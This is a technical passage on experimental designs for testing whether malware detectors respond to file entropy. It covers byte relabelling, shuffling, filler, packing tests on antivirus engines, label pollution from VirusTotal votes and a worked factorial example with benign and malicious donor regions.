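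Relabelling only part of a file preserves the entropy of windows inside that part but can slightly shift whole-file entropy. For example, zeros in the headers stay zeros while zeros in the code become another value. The choice of mapping can also test whether a raw-byte model detects high entropy through a shortage of zero bytes. One could compare a mapping that leaves zero unchanged with one that changes it to another value, since both preserve entropy but only the second changes where the zeros are.

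Shuffling the bytes of a region destroys their order but keeps the region's histogram and overall entropy. Shuffling can still greatly change the entropy of local windows. For example, in a region whose first half is zeros and second half is random bytes, 256-byte windows have an entropy of either 0 or about 7.17 bits, apart from any window that crosses the middle. After shuffling, nearly every window has about 4.3 bits. Shuffling only within consecutive 256-byte blocks avoids this, since each block keeps its own bytes.

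| Change | Whole-file entropy | Entropy of local windows | Byte histogram | Content and order | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel all bytes | Kept | Kept | Same counts, different values | Content changed, pattern of repeats kept | Kept |
| Shuffle a region | Kept | Can change | Kept | Destroyed | Kept |
| Shuffle within blocks | Kept | Kept for each block | Kept | Destroyed within blocks | Kept |
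| Move whole blocks | Kept | Kept for each block | Kept | Kept within blocks, position changed | Kept |
| Replace with random bytes | Usually raised | Usually raised | Flattened | Destroyed | Kept |
| Replace with zeros | Usually lowered | Lowered to 0 | More zeros | Destroyed | Kept |
| Append filler | Depends on the filler | Original windows kept, new ones added | Usually changed | Original bytes kept | Increased |

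Relabelling also preserves something that shuffling destroys, which is the dependence between neighbouring bytes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, measure this dependence with mutual information. For bytes k places apart, it is

I_k = Σ P_k(x, y) log₂ [P_k(x, y) / (P_k(x) P_k(y))]

where P_k(x, y) is the share of such pairs in which the earlier byte is x and the later one is y. The value is 0 if the earlier byte gives no information about the later one. Renaming the byte values leaves the sum unchanged, while shuffling a long region brings it close to 0. A detector whose score survives relabelling but not shuffling within blocks may therefore be using repetition or regularity instead of entropy.

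Random data, such as ciphertext, still look random after their bytes are relabelled or shuffled, so a detector should give them about the same score whether or not it relies on entropy. These tests are therefore informative mainly on ordinary code and data. On packed regions, they measure how much the score varies when nothing relevant has changed.

The table also shows that an experimenter can change a file's content completely without changing its entropy, but cannot change its entropy without changing its bytes. Relabelling can therefore isolate the effect of content, but no single edit can isolate the effect of entropy. The best alternative is to change entropy in several ways that have different side effects. If the detector's score moves the same way each time, entropy is a more plausible cause than any one side effect. An experimenter can also separate the effects of content and entropy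 by replacing bytes with benign material matched on entropy.

### A worked example with filler

Consider a benign installer that consists almost entirely of compressed data. It is 100 KB long, its bytes are close to uniform, and its whole-file entropy is about 8.0 bits. Now add 100 KB of zeros at the end. Zeros make up about half of the new file, with p = 1/2 + 1/512, and each of the other 255 values has p = 1/512. The entropy is

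H = 0.502 × 0.994 + 255 × (1/512) × 9 ≈ 4.98 bits

Whole-file entropy has fallen by three bits, but the original bytes are unchanged, so every window within them has the same entropy as before. A detector that uses whole-file entropy should respond differently from one that looks for a high-entropy window anywhere in the file.

The file has also doubled in size, and a detector might react to that. To control for size, the experimenter adds the same amount of different filler to other copies of the original file.

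| Filler added | File size | Whole-file entropy | Original 256-byte windows | New 256-byte windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 KB | 8.00 | about 7.17 | – |
| Zeros | 200 KB | 4.98 | about 7.17 | 0 |
| One other value, repeated | 200 KB | 4.98 | about 7.17 | 0 |
| Random bytes | 200 KB | 8.00 | about 7.17 | about 7.17 |
| The values 0 to 255 in order, repeated | 200 KB | 8.00 | about 7.17 | 8.00 |

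Suppose the detector scores the original at 0.80, the copy with zeros at 0.55 and the copy with random filler at 0.60. Zeros lowered the score by 0.25, but random filler lowered it by 0.20 without changing whole-file entropy. Only the remaining 0.05 could be due to lower entropy, and even that might be a reaction to long runs of zeros. If filler that repeats another value scores differently from zeros, the byte value matters. If the ordered-sequence filler scores like zeros and unlike random bytes, the detector is probably responding to regularity rather than low entropy, since the ordered sequence has the highest possible entropy.

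The result also depends on which bytes reach the detector. MalwareFormer receives only the first 50,000, so none of these fillers could change its score, even when whole-file entropy falls by three bits. Eljamal and Hendawi's analyses by whole-file entropy and by the entropy of the model's input are therefore not interchangeable. In MalConv, each filter keeps only its strongest response, so extra bytes can add a stronger response but cannot dilute an existing one (leaving aside the padding the network adds to short files). The filler does dilute EMBER's byte histogram, but it leaves the section entropies unchanged because it lies in the overlay.

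### What different detectors should do

An experimenter can distinguish several explanations of a score by comparing how it responds to relabelling bytes, shuffling them and moving blocks. The table gives the expected response to relabelling every byte of a file, and to shuffling or moving the bytes in a large region of ordinary code and data.

| What the detector relies on | Relabel | Shuffle the region | Shuffle within blocks | Move whole blocks |
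|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file entropy | None | None | None | None |
| Entropy of local windows | None | Change, if the region is uneven | Little or none | Little or none |
| Overall byte frequencies, such as the share of zeros | Change | None | None | None |
| Local patterns, wherever they occur | Change | Change | Change | Little or none |
| Particular content at a fixed position | Change | Change | Change | Change |

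Real detectors combine these cues, so their responses will seldom match one row exactly. A detector that used only whole-file entropy would give exactly the same score in all four tests, as long as the relabelling covers the whole file. A single clear change in score is therefore enough to reject the hypothesis that a detector uses only whole-file entropy. The tests cannot reject the weaker hypothesis that entropy is one of several cues it uses.

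*Bytes Are All You Need* (2023) describes similar tests on ByteFormer, a network that classifies images from the raw bytes of image files. The files were JPEGs, whose compressed contents resemble packed data more than ordinary code. Baseline accuracy was 60.81% across 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell to 3.06% when the bytes of every file were put in random order, which left the byte frequencies unchanged. Applying one fixed rearrangement within every 1,024-byte window gave 18.14%. Moving the second half of each file to the front gave 60.97%, and reversing the byte order gave 61.23%.

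The network therefore learned from local order and needed very little from byte frequencies. Its reliance on position is harder to judge, because ByteFormer trained on files altered in the same way as the test files and could learn the new positions. A finished malware detector has not been trained on altered files, so moving blocks within a file might lower its accuracy considerably.

### Dose-response curves

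An experimenter can also vary the amount of filler and plot the detector's score against it, which gives a dose-response curve. For the 100 KB installer, adding enough zeros to make up 10% of the final file lowers its entropy to 7.65 bits, 25% lowers it to 6.79, and 50% to 4.98. A detector that applied a 7-bit cut-off to whole-file entropy would change its score abruptly at about 22% zeros. Random filler in the same amounts gives a second curve, and the gap between the two curves at each file size is more informative than either curve alone.

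*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a test in which benign padding made up between 5% and 25% of the models' input. The test used the same 111 malicious files at every padding level and a threshold that flags 1% of benign files.

| Model | Detection without padding | 5% padding | 25% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 78.38% | 63.06% | 41.44% |
| A2 | 88.29% | 63.96% | 50.45% |
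| S1Mal | 90.99% | 85.59% | 63.06% |

A2 lost 24 percentage points with the first 5% of padding and another 14 by 25%. S1Mal lost about 5 points with the first 5% and another 23 by 25%. A2 seems to have reacted strongly to even a small amount of unfamiliar material. The experiment did not separate the effect of the padding's entropy from that of its content, so the losses can't be attributed to entropy in particular.

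The same test shows why scores matter as well as verdicts. Padding at 25% changed none of the models' direct verdicts and about 4% of their answers to more detailed questions. These small shifts still pushed many scores below the strict threshold.

A curve of a model's responses should keep the sign of each difference. *DECAF* (You, 2026) separates the responses along a graded path into evidence, contradiction and fragility. Responses in the same direction as the final difference count as evidence, and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, any response along the way counts as fragility. Adding up absolute changes would treat all three alike.

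The order of changes can also affect the result. In tests on 72 image classifiers, You found that changing only the order in which parts of the images appeared raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence part of the response barely changed, while the fragility part grew more than fourfold. For malware, this suggests repeating a graded test with different regions altered first. A curve that keeps its shape across these repeats is better evidence that the detector responds to entropy than one that changes with the starting region.

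### Occlusion and packing tests on byte models

Occlusion replaces one part of an input and measures how far the model's score falls. If s is the score and P(x) is file x with that part replaced, the effect is s(x) − s(P(x)). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Zeiler and Fergus introduced the method for image networks by sliding a patch across a picture. Occlusion measures what one part adds when everything else is present, so it can miss evidence that occurs in two places. Removing one of two duplicate features has a similar limitation.

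Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, applied occlusion to a MalConv and to a model that looks for short byte sequences. Both had trained on about two million files. Testing every possible region of a file would have taken too long, so the researchers used a binary search:

1. Replace each half of the file in turn and score both versions.
2. Keep the half whose replacement lowers the score more.
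3. Split that half and repeat until the region is no longer than 2,048 bytes.

Fleshman and colleagues ran the search on the byte-sequence model and then tested both models on the resulting files. The replacement was either random bytes or a stretch of a benign training file. They intended the benign replacement to help check that the models were not just classifying every file with a high-entropy region as malicious. Neither kind had much effect on the 40,000 malicious files tested, and only 0.13% of them escaped the byte-sequence model. They took this as a sign that the models use evidence spread throughout a file.

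The occlusion test is weak evidence on that last point. The replaced region averaged less than 0.5% of a file, and changing 0.5% of the bytes can change whole-file entropy by at most about 0.09 bits. In a packed program with hundreds of kilobytes of compressed code, nearly all of the high-entropy data would remain. Random replacements are even less informative, because adding high-entropy bytes to a malicious file should not lower its score if the detector treats high entropy as malicious.

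Fleshman and colleagues made a much larger change in another experiment, where they packed the test files with UPX and scored them again.

| Model | False positive rate, original files | False positive rate, packed files | Malware detected, original files | Malware detected, packed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-sequence model | 7.9% | 25.2% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 31.9% | 97.2% | 92.2% |

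After packing with UPX, false alarms more than tripled for both models. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few packed benign files, which fits the later retraining experiments. But malware detection also fell, which would not happen if the models had simply learned that packed files are malicious. Packing seems to have added features the models associated with malware while hiding evidence they needed for both classes. UPX changes much besides entropy, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from entropy.

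More recent occlusion work has mostly used images of malware. *Through the Static* (2025) masks the areas that several explanation methods rated least useful, so that the classifier cannot learn from them. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) tried square masks placed according to visual importance and found no improvement on greyscale malware images. Part of the problem is that a square in the image covers scattered pieces of the file. In an image 256 pixels wide, a 32-by-32 square covers 32 separate runs of 32 bytes. The paper recommends masks that follow section boundaries and changes in entropy, which would also make occlusion a better test of whether a classifier relies on entropy.

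### Tests on encrypted network traffic

Researchers who classify encrypted network traffic have run some of the most relevant byte experiments. Their models identify an application from its packets, even though encryption makes most of the contents look random. The same experimental designs can be used to test malware detectors, although the numerical results don't carry over.

Liu and colleagues tested the model AlignTraffic on the first five recorded packets of each connection. The packet contents (the payload) averaged 7.97 bits of entropy, so one might expect the model to learn almost nothing from them.

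| Change to the packet contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.35% |
| Shuffle the contents of all five packets | 63.28% |
| Replace all contents with random bytes | 60.63% |
| Shuffle only the first packet | 61.14% |
| Shuffle only the other four | 89.04% |

Shuffling the bytes within every packet preserved their frequencies but still lowered performance by 27 points. Replacing all the bytes lowered it by about 30, so nearly all the useful information was in the byte order. That information was also concentrated in the first packet, which contains some unencrypted text from the start of the connection. Similarly, a file with an average entropy close to 8 bits can contain a small readable part, such as an unpacking routine, that determines the detector's classification.

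In the table, shuffling only the first packet gave lower accuracy than shuffling all five, although it destroys less information. Differences of two points in this experiment therefore don't mean much.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, compared different ways of hiding packet-header fields. They replaced the fields with zeros or random values, or converted them to differences between neighbouring packets, and tested these changes on six datasets with two models, a neural network called NetMamba and a decision tree. On one dataset, NetMamba's accuracy fell from 88.47% to 83.14% when addresses and port numbers were set to zero, and to 78.21% when they were randomised. Both changes hide the original values, so much of the extra loss probably comes from the random values themselves. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on average across their tests and attribute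 it to added noise. A malware experiment that raises entropy with random bytes would have the same problem.

The effect also depended on the model. On another dataset, zeroing the packets' sequence and acknowledgement numbers lowered NetMamba's score by 10.5 points and the decision tree's by only 1.4, although the same cue was available to both.

Switching encryption methods changes the bytes while keeping entropy nearly fixed. In *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), a model trained on traffic encrypted with AES-128 scored 98.61% on the same kind of traffic, but 64.24% with AES-256 and 71.28% with ChaCha20. All three methods produce data that look random, so a difference in the entropy of the encrypted data probably doesn't explain the drop. The model had probably learned other traces of the encryption method, for example in the packets' readable fields.

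### An encrypted Android app

*MalVis* (Makkawy, De Lucia and Barner, 2025) turns the compiled code of an Android app into a colour image for a neural network. The red and blue channels show the entropy of 32-byte windows, and the green channel shows the numeric value of each pair of neighbouring bytes. The researchers changed the entropy of a benign app, WhatsApp, by encrypting the first 30% of its code file with AES-256. In the new image, the red and blue channels were brighter in the encrypted part.

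This confirms that the image represents entropy as intended. It does not show whether a detector relies on entropy, because Makkawy and colleagues compared the images and did not report how a classifier's verdict changed. They also altered only one app.

The encryption mode they used, ECB, was not ideal for such a test because it turns identical 16-byte blocks of input into identical blocks of output. A long run of zeros therefore becomes a repeating 16-byte pattern, whose entropy in a 32-byte window is at most 4 bits. Random bytes average about 4.88 bits in a window that size, out of a possible 5. Some of the encrypted code may have looked much less random than properly encrypted data would.

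The MalVis image format would suit a relabelling test well, because relabelling the whole code file would change only the green channel, which holds byte values, and leave the red and blue entropy channels unchanged. If a trained MalVis network gave the same scores afterwards, its verdicts would depend on the entropy channels and not on the byte values. A large change in score would show that they also depended on the green channel.

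### The problem of unfamiliar files

The most serious objection to controlled perturbation is that an altered file may be unlike anything in the detector's training data. No compiler produces relabelled machine code, and few real programs have half their sections filled with random bytes. The score may therefore change because the file is unusual, whether or not its entropy changed.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection more precise. They point out that, for a fixed model, the edit to the input must have caused the change in score, because the experimenter changed nothing else, but it is unclear what that change means. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its response may depend on its random starting values or on arbitrary design choices. Readers will mistake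 that response for something the model learned from data.

An experimenter who can train detectors can therefore train several copies from different random starting values and compare their scores. The copies should give similar scores to ordinary files. If their scores for the altered files differ widely, the response to those files is probably an accident of training.

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much unfamiliar input can affect a model's scores. They replaced the internet addresses in network traffic with zeros, first only in the test data and then in both the training and test data. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, in per cent.

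| Model | Original data | Zeros in the test data only | Zeros in training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| YaTC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

YaTC and NetMamba recovered completely after retraining, so any useful information in the addresses was also available to these models elsewhere. Yu and colleagues correctly conclude that the performance loss on altered test data does not measure how much information a field contributes. But the recovery does not prove that the original models made no use of the addresses, since the retrained ones may have learned to use a proxy. ET-BERT, tested on a different dataset, recovered only part of its loss. The rest could reflect lost information or a poor fit between the altered data and the model's earlier pretraining.

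Retraining is therefore only a partial answer. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the retrained model is a substitute for the original. Retraining on relabelled bytes can even make the test uninformative if every file uses the same mapping, because a raw-byte network can recover its old behaviour exactly by reordering the table that turns byte values into vectors. A different random mapping for every file is more useful, because the network can then learn only from properties that survive relabelling, such as entropy, repetition and length. That network's accuracy would give a stronger baseline than a few summary numbers, though it would still describe a new detector.

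A compromise is to train the model on altered inputs from the start. Hase and colleagues did this with text classifiers by pairing each training example with a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the models became much more stable on incomplete text. This works when building a new detector, but not when testing a finished product.

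For a finished detector, sham edits are more practical. A sham edit should be about as strange as the real one but leave the property of interest unchanged. For example, adding random filler to the compressed installer leaves its whole-file entropy unchanged. The result is the difference between the effects of the real and sham edits. Matching the number of altered bytes may not be enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) matches control edits to a language model by how much they disturb its internal computation, because edits of equal size can disturb it by very different amounts. An experimenter with access to a detector's internal values could do the same by measuring how far each edit moves them.

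Another option is to keep the altered files within the range of real ones by adding no more filler than real files of that type contain. Filler is less unusual than relabelled code because ordinary programs also contain long runs of zeros and large blocks of compressed data. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) goes further by generating a realistic replacement input instead of leaving a gap. This is harder for programs because a realistic section of code has its own content, so the experimenter must again separate the effect of content from that of entropy.

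A statistical test can help catch edits that take a file outside the range of inputs familiar to the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) compares a model's internal values for altered inputs with those for validation data and calculates how surprising the altered inputs' values are. A very low probability indicates that the input is outside the familiar range, but a higher one does not prove that it is inside, since the test may have missed the difference.

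## Benign files and benign bytes as controls

Suppose an experimenter replaces the packed part of a malicious file with ordinary text from a benign program, and the detector's score falls from 0.97 to 0.40. The lower entropy could explain the drop, but so could the removal of malicious content or the addition of benign-looking material.

Benign controls help to separate these explanations. In the simplest control, the experimenter packs whole programs known to be harmless, which raises their entropy without adding anything malicious. A finer control replaces one region of a file with bytes from either a benign or a malicious donor file, matched on entropy, length and position.

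### Packing harmless programs

The experimenter scores a benign program, packs it and scores the packed copy. Packing doesn't change the program's behavior, so any new alarm is a false positive caused by something that packing did change. The experimenter should also run malware through the same packer, because a detection rate for packed malware means little without the rate at which the detector flags packed benign programs.

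Packing the programs oneself is safer than searching for benign files that are already packed. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* reports that, on average, the tools tested recognised only 63.6% of packed files as packed and named the right packer for 44.8%. Different tools attributed one file packed with Themida to UPX, ASPack and tElock, and an entropy-based tool classified it as not packed. A collection chosen with such tools would contain too many files from the packers they recognise.

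*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses similar logic as a first screen. It takes examples that contain a suspicious cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it, then checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often on them than on examples without the cue. For malware, the equivalent examples are packed or high-entropy benign files. MalwareFormer would fail this screen, since its false positive rate in the top entropy band is almost 16 standard errors above its rate elsewhere. But other properties could accompany the cue and explain the errors, so UNMASK follows the screen with tests on edited examples, such as a known program that has been packed.

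### What antivirus engines did with packed Windows programs

In an early large test in 2013, Lakshman Nataraj packed 7,983 programs from several versions of Windows with four packers and submitted the resulting 16,663 files to VirusTotal. Giovanni Vigna, who helped conduct the study, writes in Dark Reading that the engines had flagged none of the unpacked originals. *When Malware Is Packing Heat* (Balzarotti and Vigna, 2018) reports that at least ten engines flagged 0% of the files packed with UPX, 72.78% of those packed with BEP, 98.72% with NsPack and 99.88% with Upack.

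UPX compresses code and so raises its entropy, yet no UPX file reached ten detections. If many engines had shared a simple entropy threshold, some UPX files would have reached ten. The engines more likely recognised traces of the other three packers, or had learned not to flag UPX because so much legitimate software uses it.

Vigna repeated the test on a small scale in 2017 with ten benign programs and the commercial packer Obsidium. On average, 25% of the 64 engines flagged each program. Vigna warns that the engines on VirusTotal do not run in their most effective configuration, so these results may not match what customers see.

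Aghakhani and colleagues then packed 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida, which legitimate companies use to protect their software. More than ten engines flagged each of 564 packed programs, or 92%. Among six engines whose makers described them as using machine learning on static features alone, at least five flagged each of 553 programs.

In February 2019 they gave the same six engines about 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs from each packer in their lab dataset. The dataset contains only 5,235 benign files for tElock and 5,610 for PECompact, so those two benign samples must have been smaller. Each cell below gives the percentage of benign files flagged, then the percentage of malicious files.

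| Packer | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 | Engine 4 | Engine 5 | Engine 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PELock | 81.5 / 81.7 | 72.4 / 71.7 | 81.5 / 80.9 | 88.3 / 87.2 | 90.0 / 89.7 | 91.1 / 91.2 |
| PECompact | 81.8 / 81.6 | 72.2 / 71.7 | 80.5 / 80.5 | 88.4 / 87.9 | 89.7 / 89.9 | 90.9 / 91.1 |
| Obsidium | 79.0 / 77.8 | 70.2 / 69.5 | 77.0 / 75.6 | 83.7 / 82.6 | 67.5 / 67.3 | 86.6 / 86.2 |
| Petite | 78.7 / 79.0 | 68.5 / 68.9 | 74.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 83.9 | 72.1 / 73.1 | 85.5 / 85.3 |
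| tElock | 78.9 / 79.5 | 67.5 / 69.2 | 74.5 / 74.9 | 84.4 / 85.4 | 72.5 / 73.5 | 84.8 / 85.8 |
| Themida | 79.2 / 78.4 | 70.2 / 69.6 | 77.0 / 76.1 | 84.1 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 | 86.2 / 85.7 |
| MPRESS | 82.3 / 81.4 | 72.8 / 71.6 | 82.0 / 80.3 | 88.4 / 87.3 | 89.9 / 90.6 | 91.6 / 91.1 |
| kkrunchy | 78.8 / 78.9 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 76.7 | 83.1 / 83.1 | 67.3 / 67.9 | 86.7 / 86.0 |
| UPX | 78.4 / 77.6 | 70.0 / 69.4 | 76.0 / 76.3 | 82.8 / 83.0 | 67.3 / 66.9 | 85.5 / 86.0 |
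| AES-Encrypter | 79.8 / 78.7 | 69.1 / 68.7 | 75.5 / 75.6 | 85.3 / 84.8 | 73.3 / 73.3 | 85.7 / 85.8 |

The engines could not tell the packed malware from the benign files. The two numbers in each cell differ by at most 1.8 points, which is about what chance alone would produce with samples of this size, and balanced accuracy is within about a point of 50% in every cell. Without the benign files, the engines would look like moderately good detectors that catch between 66% and 91% of packed malware.

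Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines detect packing instead of maliciousness. The researchers wrote one of the packers, AES-Encrypter, themselves, so the engines are unlikely to have had a signature for it, yet they flagged its files about as often as those from well-known packers. A general property of packed files, such as high entropy or a shortage of imports and readable strings, explains this more easily than recognition of specific packers does. Engine 5 also seems to have responded to particular packers, because it flagged about 90% of the benign files from PELock, PECompact and MPRESS but at most 73.3% of those from the others.

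The table has no baseline row for the same programs before this packing. In the 2013 test, the clean verdicts on the originals served as the baseline. Here, most of seven well-known engines had judged the benign originals clean, but the six engines' own false alarm rates on them are missing. About three quarters of the benign programs had already been packed once, so the result for UPX may be worse than it would be for ordinary programs packed only once.

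A detector's developer could easily miss this problem by tracking only accuracy, which can improve as the problem gets worse. Balzarotti and Vigna trained a classifier on unpacked benign files and increased the proportion of packed files in its malware from 0% to 100%. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.8%, but its false alarm rate on packed benign files rose from 7.0% to 52.5%.

### Separating packing from its side effects

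Packing also turns a known file into an unknown one. AV-Comparatives (2026), which tests antivirus products for false alarms, notes that vendors usually whitelist very common clean files or fix alarms on them very quickly. A Windows system file may get a clean verdict because the engine recognises that exact file, and its packed copy loses this protection whatever its entropy. Packing also invalidates any digital signature. In Vigna's data, 97% of malicious programs and 40% of benign ones combined a missing or invalid signature with unpacking behaviour.

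A sham edit can control for both effects. The experimenter changes something trivial in the original, such as the date in its header. This makes the file new to the engine and invalidates its signature but leaves its entropy almost unchanged. The experimenter then measures how many more alarms the packed copy raises than the edited copy.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Windows test with commercial engines in 2025 or 2026. Recent experiments with packed benign files, such as those by Kalapala and Zhang and in *Beyond the Wrapper*, use detectors that the researchers trained themselves. In the closest recent test, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) packed 15,595 Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal (*Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*). Any change to an Android app requires a new signature, so they also tested apps that they had re-signed but not packed,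 as a sham edit. The table shows the share of previously passed apps that each engine then flagged, for the six engines with the highest rates after packing.

| Engine | Flagged after packing | Flagged after re-signing alone |
|---|---|---|
| K7GW | 100% | 36.0% |
| ESET-NOD32 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Ikarus | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Trustlook | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Microsoft | 73.2% | 11.6% |
| Fortinet | 9.4% | 6.5% |

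Without re-signing as a sham edit, ESET-NOD32 and Trustlook would have looked much alike. Packing accounts for practically all of ESET-NOD32's new alarms. But Trustlook, an engine based on machine learning, raised even more alarms after re-signing alone than after packing, so its 77.3% is no evidence that it reacts to packing.

Every engine outside the top five had a rate below 10%, so the near-universal alarms of the Windows tests did not recur on Android. These rates are not pure false alarm rates, because the packed apps included malware as well as benign apps, and an engine that had missed a malicious app could correctly flag it after packing.

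Some engines explicitly flag packing. Meng and colleagues found that many engines returned names such as "Android/Packed" for the packed apps, and F-Secure says one of its Windows detections means that the file was compressed by a packer associated with malware. Such an alarm may reflect a deliberate rule rather than a shortcut that a model learned from its data. Either way, the owner of a harmless packed program sees it flagged, and researchers who count alarms as votes record a vote that it is malicious.

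### How false alarms become training labels

Researchers often label files by how many VirusTotal engines flag them. In *EMBER2024*, a file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products detect it, and as benign only if none detects it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of four detections. Most of the 564 packed Windows programs with more than ten detections would probably count as malware under rules like these, which Aghakhani and colleagues call dataset pollution.

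A stricter detection threshold can keep packed benign programs from being labeled as malware, but the dataset is still biased if it leaves them out of the benign class. Most of the Themida files had too many detections to count as benign under the original EMBER's rule and too few to count as malware, so EMBER would have excluded them.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 malicious programs, 750 of them packed, and 1,000 benign ones, 300 of them packed. The engines flag 270 of the packed benign programs, and every malicious program passes the threshold for malware.

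| Labelling rule | Packed files labelled malicious | Packed files labelled benign | Share of packed files labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 750 | 300 | 71% |
| Low threshold, which counts the 270 as malware | 1,020 | 30 | 97% |
| High threshold, which drops the 270 | 750 | 30 | 96% |

Either rule makes packing look like nearly perfect evidence of malware. The low threshold also distorts the test results, because a detector that correctly passed the 270 harmless programs would appear to miss 270 malicious ones, while one that flagged every packed file would appear 97% accurate on those files. A high threshold also tends to make the test easier. *LAMDA* (2025), another Android collection, reports that stricter thresholds exclude many possibly malicious apps and leave malware with more distinctive features.

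Label checks in the 2020 study suggest that the source of a label matters. An antivirus company that runs files to observe their behaviour had labelled 15,736 programs benign. A majority vote of seven VirusTotal engines did not confirm 2,690 (17%) of those labels, compared with 2% of the company's malicious labels. EMBER's labels already came from antivirus votes, and the same majority vote disagreed with only 23 of the 55,312 EMBER labels that matched the company's. Agreement between two sets of antivirus votes is therefore poor evidence that either is right. Aghakhani and colleagues discarded the disputed files and do not report how many were packed, so it is unclear whether packing explains the 17%.

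F-Secure says that a later database update usually fixes a false alarm, so some wrong labels are eventually corrected. The 30-day wait in EMBER2024 gives vendors time to make these corrections. But AV-Comparatives expects most false alarms to involve programs with few users, which vendors have less reason to notice. An experimenter who packs known programs can avoid the problem by giving each packed copy the original's label and ignoring the vendors' votes on the copy.

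### Replacing one region at a time

Packing changes too much of a file to isolate the effect of entropy, but region-level controls change less. The experimenter replaces a region of a malicious file, the host, with the same number of bytes from a donor file. The donor bytes come from benign or malicious files and have high or low entropy, which gives four kinds of replacement. The experimenter tries each of the four in the same position in every host.

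This is a standard factorial experiment, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. No published study appears to have run the full design on a malware detector. Fleshman and colleagues came close when they replaced regions with random or benign bytes, but they used no malicious donors and did not match entropy. Meng and colleagues removed parts of apps and combined apps of different origins, but did not control entropy either.

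Matching matters because origin and entropy are often correlated. Kale and colleagues base their detector partly on the observation that malicious regions of malware files tend to have higher entropy than benign regions. A randomly chosen benign donor would therefore usually change both origin and entropy. High-entropy benign bytes are easy to find. Qaiser and colleagues note that compressed archives, self-extracting installers and media files fall in the same entropy range as packed malware.

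Low-entropy malicious donors are harder to choose. Mantovani and colleagues found that much low-entropy malware is packed, and Cisco Talos notes in its summary of their study that some packers keep entropy low by adding padding bytes. Encrypted bytes mixed with padding can match a benign donor's average entropy without containing any readable code. Experimenters should therefore take these donors from malware they have confirmed is unpacked, and match entropy in short windows as well as over the whole region.

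A region from a malicious file may also contain nothing malicious. Meng and colleagues divided the code of 150 malicious Android apps into modules and tested each module without the others. About 20% of the modules accounted for roughly 70% of the engines' detections. In one app, 29 engines flagged the complete version and 6 flagged it with all its code removed. When its three modules were tested one at a time, 17, 21 and 6 engines flagged them, so the third module added no detections. If most donors resemble that third module, the experiment will show little effect of origin, however well the detector recognises malicious code.

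Finally, the design needs a sham replacement, such as swapping the two halves of the host's original region. The swap creates new breaks in the data but keeps the region's content, overall entropy and length.

### A worked example

Suppose the host scores 0.97 before any change and 0.95 after the sham replacement, and the four kinds of donor produce the following invented average scores.

| Donor | High entropy | Low entropy | Difference |
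|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Benign | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.40 | |

Write S with two letters for the average score in each cell, M or B for the donor's origin and H or L for its entropy. Then

Entropy effect = ½ [(S_MH − S_ML) + (S_BH − S_BL)] = ½ (0.15 + 0.50) = 0.325

Origin effect = ½ [(S_MH − S_BH) + (S_ML − S_BL)] = ½ (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.225

Interaction = (S_BH − S_BL) − (S_MH − S_ML) = 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35

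The interaction measures how much the effect of entropy depends on the donor's origin. Here it is larger than either average effect, so neither average describes the detector well. Raising the entropy of benign donors adds 0.50 to the score, while raising the entropy of malicious donors adds only 0.15.

The example also shows why the fall from 0.97 to 0.40 at the start was ambiguous. The sham replacement accounts for 0.02 of it. If the experimenter lowers the entropy before changing the origin, entropy accounts for 0.15 of the remaining 0.55 and origin for 0.40. In the opposite order, entropy accounts for 0.50 and origin for 0.05. Averaging the two orders gives the effects defined above, 0.325 for entropy and 0.225 for origin. With an interaction this large, I would report all four scores and not just the averages.

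Part of the interaction comes from the scale, because a score of 0.80 has little room to rise. In log-odds, higher entropy adds 2.60 for benign donors and 1.56 for malicious ones. The ratio of these effects is 1.7, compared with 3.3 on the raw score scale, so the interaction is smaller but remains.

Repeating the experiment with benign hosts provides another check. If replacing part of a harmless program with bytes from high-entropy benign donors raises its score, malicious content cannot be the reason, because none was removed or added.

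### Why encrypted donors look alike

The 0.05 in the table shows that the detector hardly distinguishes benign from malicious donors at high entropy, but this does not prove that it considers only entropy there. Well-encrypted bytes look random regardless of the original content, so even an ideal static detector would give encrypted benign and encrypted malicious donors the same score.

The AES-Encrypter experiment confirms this, since the forest did no better than chance once the researchers had removed the indirect clues. We should therefore expect no origin effect at the top of the entropy scale from any detector, good or bad, so testing for one there is more useful as a check on the donors than on the detector. If encrypted donors did show a clear origin effect, the likely cause would be a leak, such as a readable archive header at the start of some of them.

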